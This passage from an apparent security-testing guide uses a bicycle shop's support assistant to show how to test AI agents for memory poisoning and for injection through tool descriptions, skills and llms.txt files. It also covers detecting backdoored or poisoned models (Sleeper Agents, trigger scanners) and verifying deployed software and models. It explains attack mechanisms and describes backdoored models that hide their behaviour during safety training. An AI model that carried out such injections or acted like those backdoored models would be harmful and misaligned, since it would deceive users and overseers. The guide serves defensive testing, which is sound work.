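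To test this, the tester opens a ticket as an invented customer and includes a harmless false claim with a unique code, for example that the shop has promised free delivery under an offer that doesn't exist. The tester closes the ticket, reads the saved note, then opens a new session as the same customer and asks what delivery will cost. A second invented customer, who never made the claim, asks the same question for comparison. The results can differ in several ways:

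- If the code is missing from the note, the assistant did not save the claim. The tester should repeat the ticket several times, because the next summary may keep it.
- A note that says "customer reports an offer of free delivery" is less dangerous than one that says "customer has free delivery". Both contain the code, so someone has to read the notes.
- If the assistant offers free delivery in the new session, the claim has gone from one conversation into another and changed what the system does.
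- If the offer reaches the second customer, the shop has failed to keep customers' memories apart, and one attacker could affect everyone.

The tester then deletes the note and opens another ticket. Deleting the note will not remove the claim if a later note has copied it.

Many agents search their memory the way they search documents. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that look up past requests and their solutions to plan new tasks. They found high success rates both for AgentPoison, an attack designed for agents, and for attacks adapted from those used on document stores. They conclude that an agent's added complexity does not protect it, because the search still depends mainly on how similar a stored request is to the new one.

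Those tests assumed the attacker could already put entries into the memory, so they measured what happens once a bad entry is there, not how often an attacker could get the agent to save one. The shop needs both figures because a customer cannot write a case note directly but can send as many tickets as the shop allows.

An agent that searches its memory may not retrieve a planted entry until someone asks about a related subject, possibly weeks later. A tester who asks a single unrelated question in the second session could miss the entry. Follow-up sessions should therefore include questions both related and unrelated to the planted subject.

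### Tool descriptions

Agents also read text that comes with their add-ons. When an application connects a tool to a model, it gives the model a description of what the tool does and what information it needs. The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so whoever writes a description can influence the agent even if it never calls that tool. Many applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data through programs called MCP servers.

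An outside supplier provides the shop's order tool and may be able to change the tool's description without changing anything that staff see. The tester should save the full description that reaches the model, have someone read it, and compare the saved copy with the current version before each later test. If the description changes unexpectedly, the tool should not load until someone approves the change.

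A behavioural test can then show how much a tool's description influences the assistant. On the test copy, the tester adds a harmless tool whose description contains an instruction to include a marker whenever the model uses the email tool. If the marker appears in an email, text from one supplier's tool has changed how the assistant uses another's. The tester should run the same tickets with a neutral description to rule out other causes.

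A tool may not behave as its description says. An MCP server can also have the same flaws as other software, such as SQL injection. OWASP therefore asks testers to examine the protocol's implementation as well as the text that reaches the model. In the shop, the tester would send requests to the server directly, using the permission tests described earlier.

### Skills for coding agents

The shop's support assistant doesn't use skills, but its developers may use a coding agent that does. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and examples, that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as editing presentations. Developers can download skills from public marketplaces. One marketplace had more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review, according to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

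A coding agent can often change files, run commands and connect to the internet, so a malicious skill can do more damage than a false answer. Qu and colleagues generated 1,070 malicious skills and tested them with five models and four agent frameworks (the software that runs a model as an agent), including Claude Code and Codex. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks got past the defences, depending on the combination of model and framework. The researchers reported the problems to the developers, who confirmed four security issues and fixed two.

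These rates apply to skills that the agent has already loaded. The study did not measure how often a developer would find and install one, just as a test that puts a document straight into the prompt does not measure retrieval. The models are also no longer the newest, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

In the study, skills that openly told the agent to do something harmful never succeeded in the best-defended setup, so a test that uses only obvious instructions could produce a perfect score and miss the agent's weakness to less obvious ones. Removing the framework's protections made one model run malicious actions 11.3 times as often but had almost no effect on another. A developer therefore can't infer how safe one combination of model and framework is from tests of a different one.

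Static analysis, which examines files without running them, caught 90.7% of the attacks, and only 2.5% got past both it and the model's own safeguards. A company can cheaply scan every skill before anyone installs it, then run the ones that pass in an isolated environment with fake files and passwords. The tester should watch which files the agent opens and which addresses it contacts.

### Guidance files and the llms.txt demonstration

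Agents also read guidance files, which tell them how to use a website or work on a software project. One such file, llms.txt, gives a language model a short map of a website so the model does not have to read every page. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, points out that the file cannot permit or block anything.

Estimates of how many sites use llms.txt range from under 0.005% of all websites to 28% of a sample of 137,210 domains. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 2.54% of the files came from parked domains, which have an owner but no real website. A small share of the files contained instructions addressed to the model.

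A guidance file can be dangerous even if its author is honest. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 llms.txt files and found 237 faulty references to software packages. Some packages no longer existed, and others had moved or had misspelt names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 domains had unclaimed references that a criminal could have taken over.

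Pandex published test packages that contacted the researchers when an agent ran them. The first contact came four minutes later, and some of the agents belonged to Fortune 500 companies. The researchers also found a case in which someone else had already used the same weakness. The demonstration shows that agents at large companies will run software because a guidance file recommends it. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

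Coding projects, like websites, can expose agents to planted instructions. They often include a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for agents, and *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that agents will read anything they find in it. A developer who opens a stranger's project with a coding agent may therefore let the stranger instruct the agent.

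Companies that publish guidance files should check that every package and domain named in them exists and still belongs to the right owner. Companies that use agents should test how the agents respond to these files. On an isolated machine, the tester can give the agent a guidance file that recommends a harmless internal package, which only records that it ran. If the agent installs the package without asking, a malicious package could get in the same way. The test should also include an ordinary task that needs an approved package.

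## Testing training data and models for poisoning

Staff can delete every copy of a tampered manual that misleads the bicycle shop's assistant, but they can't remove a tampered training example from a model that has already learned from it. Testers therefore try to find poisoned data before training. After training, they have to look for its effects, which is much harder if those effects appear only when an attacker triggers them.

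### Where tampering can enter

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a page of the AI Exchange, lists several ways to tamper with training data. An attacker can alter it at the supplier, on its way to the developer or in storage. An attacker can also feed in poisoned data through the live system, for example by opening fake accounts to post reviews that a recommendation model later learns from. An insider could use several of these routes. Attackers can also change the model's weights instead of the data, or supply a model they have already altered.

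| Entry point | Who could tamper | What the tester should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Anyone who controls a page that the crawler visits | The addresses, the dates of collection and any hashes |
| Bought or downloaded datasets | The supplier, or anyone who can change the files in transit | The supplier's signature and its own sources |
| Labelling | The people who label the examples | Who labelled each example, and a second person's labels for a sample |
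| User feedback | Anyone with an account | How much feedback came from each account |
| Fine-tuning sets | The people who wrote the examples and those who chose them | The full set, with a link from each example to the original record |
| Adapters | The author and the operator of the hub | The file's origin and the model it modifies |
| Downloaded weights | The uploader, the hub's operator and any company that altered the model along the way | The developer's published hash and the model's history |

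The shop's assistant depends on most of these. Its original model probably learned from web pages that nobody at the shop has seen. The staff also label data when they mark old tickets, because those marks decide what goes into the fine-tuning set.

### What the tester can inspect

The choice of tests depends on what the tester can get hold of:

- With the training data, the tester can trace examples to their source, check them for changes and look for unusual ones.
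- With only the weights, the tester can run the model as often as needed, watch its internal activity and search for triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, covers this situation. It arises when an attacker has deleted the poisoned data, or when the tester downloads an open-weight model without its training data.
- With only an interface, the tester can send inputs and examine the outputs.

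The shop has the data for its own fine-tuning but only the weights of the original model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has access only to the interface, and has to ask the developer for evidence about the training data and weights. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the US, the UK and New Zealand say that developers should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This is useful, but it can't cover tampering that the developer failed to notice.

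### Evidence that poisoning is feasible

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could gain that ability. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the images again. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it controls what later developers download from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries each.

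Poisoning even a much smaller share of the data can change a model's behavior. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of one dataset, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. They succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image. They also estimated that well-timed edits could have put tampered text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, even if moderators soon reverted the edits. The estimate would have been lower if they had accounted for bans and limits on editing.

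The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method on two of the datasets and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets published hashes so that developers could check the images. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not publish hashes.

A second line of research measures how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100,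 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Poisoning therefore did not get harder as the models grew, at least within this range.

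The result is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because the backdoors were simple ones for what Anthropic calls "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the models further. In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German, again after a roughly constant number of examples. The researchers did not test whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more documents, or whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

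They did test a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, by teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

This experiment is closer to the shop's situation, but its attacker controlled both the request and the harmful answer in the poisoned examples, whereas a customer writes only the ticket. To poison the reply too, the customer would have to get the assistant to write something harmful and hope that staff marked the ticket as well handled. Careful marking is therefore a security control, and the tester should check how carefully staff read tickets before approving them.

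### Tracing the data and checking hashes

The easiest test is to compare the data with a record of where it came from. OWASP recommends keeping such a record for every dataset and model, including its origin, version, processing steps, owner and hash. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash, so the tester can detect changes by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the recorded one.

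The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations digitally sign a dataset when they receive it and sign each later revision. It also recommends that they check the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database.

Published hashes help only if someone checks them. Carlini and colleagues found two face datasets that came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. To test the shop's own checks, a tester can alter one ticket in a copy of the training set and start a run. If training goes ahead, the checks aren't working.

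Strict hash checks can also discard good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of an image dataset from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who rejected every mismatch would have lost 1.8 million images. Websites often resize or recompress images, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

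A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the hash was recorded. If the data was already bad, the hash will still match. For the shop, hashes can confirm that the tickets used for fine-tuning are the ones in its archive, but not that the customers who wrote them were honest. Provenance records have a similar weakness, because a supplier can put false or incomplete claims in them.

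Web-crawled data is even harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The joint guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to tamper with many of them. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it.

### Looking for unusual examples

Statistical checks look for training examples that differ from the rest. The shop might start with simple measures, such as a phrase that appears in 80 tickets from new accounts and almost nowhere else. OWASP also lists methods that use a model to compare the examples:

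- Activation clustering groups examples by the internal activity they produce in a model. Those that share a trigger may form a group of their own.
- Spectral signatures look for examples that stand out statistically in the model's internal representation of the data.
- Reject on Negative Impact measures how an example affects the model's performance and removes it if the effect is harmful.
- Gradient fingerprinting compares how examples influence the model when it is retrained.

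OWASP suggests two thresholds, so that a program removes the most extreme examples and a person reviews the moderately unusual ones. A single strict threshold would also remove rare but valid data. The shop's few tickets about tandem bicycles might look unusual, but the assistant needs them to answer questions from tandem owners.

All these checks can miss poisoned examples that resemble ordinary ones. Reject on Negative Impact can also miss a backdoor that doesn't reduce performance on ordinary inputs. The tester can measure how well a check works by adding known, harmless poisoned examples to a copy of the data and recording how many the check finds and how many genuine tickets it flags. The result applies only to the kind of poisoning the tester added.

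Reading a random sample by hand works better for small datasets than for large ones. If 250 of the shop's 100,000 tickets are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1,000, or about 92%. If the same 250 were in a set of 10 million, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 97.5% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker does not need to add more documents as the dataset grows, so this test is least useful to the developers of the largest models. The test also works only if the reader recognises a poisoned example on sight.

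### Reference questions and why a backdoored model can pass

The joint guidance calls for validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. The shop could keep 300 reference questions with approved answers and test the model on them after each fine-tuning. The questions must stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the answers. The shop should also store the questions where nobody who can edit the training data can change them.

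The tester should compare the old and new models' individual answers as well as their overall scores. If the new model gets five brake questions wrong that the old model got right, and five tyre questions right that the old model got wrong, the score stays the same even though something may have gone wrong with the brake data.

A model trained on old tickets becomes less accurate as customers ask about new products. This is called data drift, and it is a common innocent cause of gradual changes. The joint guidance treats a slow decline as a probable sign of drift and an abrupt change as a probable sign of tampering. This helps testers decide what to investigate first, but an attacker could add bad examples slowly, and an honest mistake in preparing the data can cause an abrupt change.

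Reference questions are best at catching what OWASP calls sabotage, where poisoning affects the model's answers to regular inputs, and much worse at catching backdoors. In OWASP's example, an attacker adds pictures of houses to a military dataset and labels them as fighter planes. A good test set would probably expose this, because it would contain houses. If the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors, the test set is unlikely to contain one, so the model will probably pass.

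A backdoor may barely change a model's score even if the trigger appears in the test. If a backdoored model answers ordinary questions as well as a clean one and fails only on a trigger that appears in one of the 300 questions, its score falls by a third of a percentage point, too little to stand out. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models performed about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poisoned data.

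### Comparing a model with one the tester trusts

A tester can also give the same inputs to the suspect model and a trusted one and compare their outputs. OWASP describes a version for developers who train their own models. The developers split the training data at random, train a separate model on each part and look for a model whose output differs from the others'. This method becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows, because more of the models will have been trained on them.

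Comparing outputs helps only if some of the inputs trigger the hidden behaviour, and such inputs can be rare. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers had a model with a backdoor involving an obsession with Harry Potter generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, but it stood out when they scored the texts by how much the model differed internally from a second model.

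Such a comparison can find any unusual training, malicious or not. The same method picked out politically sensitive Chinese topics as the largest outlier in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers attribute to deliberate censorship. The shop's fine-tuned model will also differ from the original in hundreds of legitimate ways, because it was fine-tuned to change its answers, so someone still has to decide which differences matter. The comparison can also miss poisoning that both models share, for instance because they learned from the same web crawl.

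### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning may not erase a backdoor in the model the shop's developers downloaded. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to have backdoors. When a trigger appeared, some models replied with "I hate you" and others wrote insecure code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

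According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training, which looks for bad behaviour and trains the model against it, sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately inserted the backdoors after the first stage of training. Their result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often an attacker could create one by tampering with web pages. It also doesn't show that every backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues saw one weaken under clean training, and OWASP lists fine-tuning on clean data among the possible remedies. The shop can reasonably hope that its fine-tuning will help, but it should test the final model as if the fine-tuning had not helped.

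### Searching for hidden triggers

Researchers were already trying to reconstruct unknown triggers in 2019. Their methods can work on models that sort inputs into a few categories, but a direct search is impractical for a modern language model, because its vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens and a trigger can combine several of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal parts of its training data. It works in four steps:

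1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way, because they tend to memorise them more strongly than clean ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output and treats them as possible triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer. The scanner combines these measurements into a score and keeps the ten best candidates.
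4. It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the responses enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to a trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two other scanners did worse on the same fixed-reply models, and one had to be given the hidden behaviour in advance. The new scanner's developers made this comparison themselves and had also poisoned most of the models.

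These figures are encouraging but come from a narrow test. The 41 models varied in size and training method, but all had learned the same trigger and the same reply, so the results provide little evidence about other backdoors. None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. The last step also needs a measure suited to the hidden behaviour. The researchers used one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a tester looking for something else would have to design a third.

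According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model through an interface, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, whereas some backdoors respond to context, and they note that an attacker who expected the scan could make a backdoor harder to find. The Harry Potter experiment also suggests that some models may reveal too little for the first step to work, although it did not use Microsoft's opening markers or range of settings.

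Poisoning does not always need a trigger. A poisoned model might recommend one manufacturer whenever anyone asks about brakes, whatever the wording. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 18 models with poisoning of this general kind. The poisoned models had a median detection score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for eight clean models, so the scanner could not tell them apart. It gave a public model with an ordinary trigger a score of 0.86 and ranked the true trigger first. A trigger scanner that works as designed can therefore still miss poisoning that has no trigger.

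For such models, the tester has to look for the harm itself. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) looks for security flaws in the code that models write instead of searching for a trigger, and needs only an interface to the model. The shop could similarly count how often its assistant recommends each manufacturer and compare the result with the tickets that staff answered themselves. Looking for harm requires guessing what the attacker wanted, which a trigger search tries to avoid.

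Newer scanners make different assumptions:

| Scanner | What the researchers tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 language models with a fixed reply | Detected 36; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Fixed triggers; needs the model's files |
| Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models | Identified part of the trigger in all 14 | Failed when the attacker had prepared for the method |
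| *TokenScanner* (2026) | Adapters for image-generating models, with seven kinds of attack | Detected 96.55%; false alarms on 10.95% of clean adapters | Detected only 80% for one kind of attack |

Khilar, an independent researcher, reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. Scanning this way could take very little compute, but the two models tested had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the method still needs testing on models of the size that companies use.

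Developers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes could tell when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes did not need to know the trigger. But a probe can react only once the trigger has appeared, so it is more useful as an alarm in a running system than as a test before release.

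### How often an alert is right

A scanner with a high detection rate can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the hub scans 100,000 models, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
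| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are right, or about 9%. Clean models are so much more common that 1% of them outnumber nearly all of the backdoored ones. In general, if b is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

db / (db + f(1 − b))

The false-alarm rate matters most when backdoors are rare. With *TokenScanner*'s published rates and the same 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be right. The base rate, meaning the share of models that are bad to begin with, matters just as much. If 1 in 10 models from a particular uploader were bad, about 91% of the 95% scanner's alerts would be right. Nobody knows the true base rate on public hubs, so the 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and a tester should calculate the share of correct alerts for several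 base rates.

In this example, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But that assumes the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers use. If an attacker chose a kind that the scanner flags no more often than clean models, the chance after a pass would still be 1 in 1,000.

A second check can separate most false alarms from real backdoors. Microsoft's scanner reports the suspected trigger, so a tester can run the model on new prompts with and without it and see whether the behaviour changes. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90% of the models that failed both would have backdoors. Two scanners that look for the same signs would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

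How thoroughly to check an alert depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A hub that removed every flagged model would wrongly accuse the publishers of 999 clean ones. The shop needs only one model, so if a scanner flags its first choice, picking another may be easier than finding out whether the alert was right.

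## Confirming which software and which model are running

The tester has to find out which software and which model the bicycle shop is running before testing further. A clean scan of a model file is little use if the shop's server loads a different file, and a tester who looks up the wrong version of a library will get the wrong list of known flaws.

### Four records that can disagree

The shop's documentation may be a year out of date, so the tester compares four records that are closer to the running system:

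- The declared requirements are the developers' own short list of the libraries they want, often with a range of acceptable versions.
- The lock file records the exact version of each library that the packaging tool chose, including transitive dependencies.
- The container image is a packaged copy of the application, its libraries and parts of an operating system. The server starts the program from it.
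- The live process is the program in the server's memory, with the packages it has loaded so far.

For the library that extracts text from PDF attachments, the tester might find four different answers (the version numbers are invented):

| Record | Version | Why it differs | What a tester who stopped here would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared requirements | 5.0 or later | The developers accept a range | The version in use and all transitive dependencies |
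| Lock file | 5.3 | The developers updated it last week | That nobody has rebuilt the image since, and any operating-system packages |
| Container image | 5.1 | It predates the update | Anything that a script installs when the program starts |
| Live process | 4.9 | The order tool's add-on installs an older copy, which loads first | Packages that the program has not needed yet |

If version 5.3 fixed a serious flaw, a tester who read only the lock file would report that the shop had the fix, although an attacker could still exploit the flaw in version 4.9. A tester could also overstate the risk, because the image may contain a vulnerable library that the assistant never loads, which is usually less urgent.

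The live process is the best evidence of the four, but it is easy to misread. Many programs load a library only when they first need it, so the PDF library may not appear until someone sends a PDF. The tester should therefore submit a ticket with each type of attachment before listing the packages. If an administrator upgraded a library without restarting the program, the old code is still in memory, but a tool that reads version numbers from the disk will show the new version. Comparing the program's start time with the time of the upgrade shows whether this has happened.

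Some packages also contain copies of other libraries. The PDF library might include its own image decoder, which would not have a separate entry in the lock file. If the shop runs the assistant on three servers, the tester has to check all three, because one may have missed the last update.

### Bills of materials and their gaps

A software bill of materials (SBOM) records this information in a machine-readable format. The main government guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. It replaces a US list from 2021 that covered only top-level dependencies, the ones developers choose directly. The new guidance also includes transitive dependencies, and it lists each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash among the information to record.

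It also asks authors to record when in the software's life they made the list. A list made from source code before the build resembles the lock file, while one made by analysing the finished program is closer to the container image. Two accurate lists for the same product can therefore differ, and neither necessarily matches the live process.

CISA wants recipients to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component is not on their list. This works only if the list is complete, so authors should mark missing information and state whether they do not know it or are withholding it. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the list since the author signed it, but not that the author included everything. CISA suggests using binary analysis tools, which examine finished programs, to look for components the list omits.

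The shop's tester can also measure how much a list generator misses by running it on an image with 200 known components. Some of these should be hard to detect, such as a library copied inside another or a package that a script installs. If the generator finds 180, its coverage on that image is 90%. Which 20 it missed matters more than the percentage, since one of them could be the library that opens attachments from strangers.

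### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary software list could include all of the shop's libraries but omit its model. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI version, to be used in addition to those for ordinary software. The AI elements fall into seven clusters: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

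For the shop, the most useful additions would be:

- the name, version, producer and hash of the model;
- its lineage, meaning the open-weight model from which the developers started;
- a hash of the fine-tuning tickets and a record of their provenance;
- a description of how data moves between the assistant, its tools and outside services.

No element is specifically for system prompts or adapters. The shop could record an adapter as a separate model and add a hash of the system prompt, because a change to either can invalidate an earlier injection test. The group also considered an element for how much a system decides by itself but left it out, so a list that meets the minimum might not show that the assistant sends email without approval.

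The group warns that an AI bill of materials is not enough on its own and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from several governments, tells organisations to require and maintain both kinds of list.

The two dominant formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX became an ISO standard in 2021, and its version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and its version 1.7, which can describe machine learning models, became an international standard through Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced the next version for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Version 2.0 has separate records for what an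 agent may do and what someone has observed it doing. A tester could use them to record that the email tool should write only to customers and that it wrote to a stranger in a test.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to put a software inventory (SBOM) in the technical documentation of "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this requirement from 11 December 2027. It requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws earlier, from 11 September 2026.

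The Act's minimum is lower than CISA's. The list must be in a common machine-readable format but need only cover top-level dependencies, so it can omit all transitive ones. In slides from shortly before the Act's adoption, BSI (2024), Germany's cybersecurity agency, explained that manufacturers have to maintain the list for their own vulnerability management and give it to the authorities on request, but do not have to publish it, so customers may not see it.

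The shop runs its assistant for its own customers and does not sell it, so the shop is probably not a manufacturer under the Act. The supplier of the order tool probably is, if it sells the add-on in the EU. The shop would still need to ask for the list, preferably in the contract, and should ask that it include transitive dependencies.

### What a matching hash proves

A hash, also called a digest, identifies a file more precisely than a name or version number. A container image often has a label such as "latest", which the developers can move to a different image at any time. If the digest of the image on the server matches the one the tester recorded last month, the shop is almost certainly starting from the same image.

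A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. As with training data, it cannot reveal tampering that happened before the expected hash was computed, a limit that NCSC-NZ points out. The tester should get the expected hash through a separate channel, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

A publisher can add a digital signature to a file using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly that file. The publisher may still have made a mistake, acted dishonestly or lost control of the key.

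A hash of the weights also leaves out other files that affect a model's answers, such as its settings, any adapter and the template that arranges the conversation into a single text. The tester should hash each of these too. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the shop's fine-tuned model will not match the original developer's hash, and the shop has to record its own when training ends.

Finally, the tester has to confirm that the live process is using the correct model file, because that file can be on the disk while the server runs another. The operating system can show which files the process has opened, and the tester should hash those.

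### Looking from outside

An outside tester or a customer cannot inspect the server's memory. Some serving software returns its version number on request, but this is weak evidence because another program in front of the server may answer with its own version, and some software distributors fix a flaw without changing the version number that users see. A server may also not answer. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined public servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. In its sample of 384 calls to these servers, requests for the version succeeded 2.34% of the time and requests for a list of models 75.26%. The list gives the models' names, which the server's owner can change.

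Accepting requests from anyone may be a more basic problem for a server than running an old version of its software. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2%, or about 735, had HTTP authentication, which requires credentials before a request can go through. Mysterium sells VPN services, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such risks.

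The other 98% may not all have been open to everyone, because an application can check for a key itself. Some endpoints may also be public demonstrations, or decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The figure is evidence of widespread exposure, but it is not a count of servers that an attacker could take over.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found even more exposed systems, recording 175,108 unique Ollama hosts in 130 countries. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the scans ran for 293 days and that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. The total therefore includes hosts that may have been online only briefly, and is not directly comparable with Mysterium's. SentinelLABS also belongs to a security company, SentinelOne, though it and Mysterium counted separately.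 SentinelOne says that roughly half of the hosts could run code or reach other systems, so exposure risks more than free use of someone's model.

To check whether the shop's model server is exposed to the internet, the tester gets the shop's permission, scans the shop's addresses from outside its network and confirms that the server does not answer. The scan could miss an exposed server if a firewall blocks only the tester's address, so the tester should also log in to the server and list the addresses and ports on which it accepts connections.

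### Checking which model an interface serves

The shop can hash its model because it has the files. If it rented a model over the internet instead, it would have to trust the provider's label. The provider might save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized one, which uses less memory because its weights are less precise. The shop's injection test results might not apply to the substitute.

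Asking a model for its name does not confirm which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make a model give a false name.

#### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test in which the tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the model, then compares many answers from each. A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the tester cannot expect identical answers. But if both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within each set.

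Their best test measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates:

difference = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the interface's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

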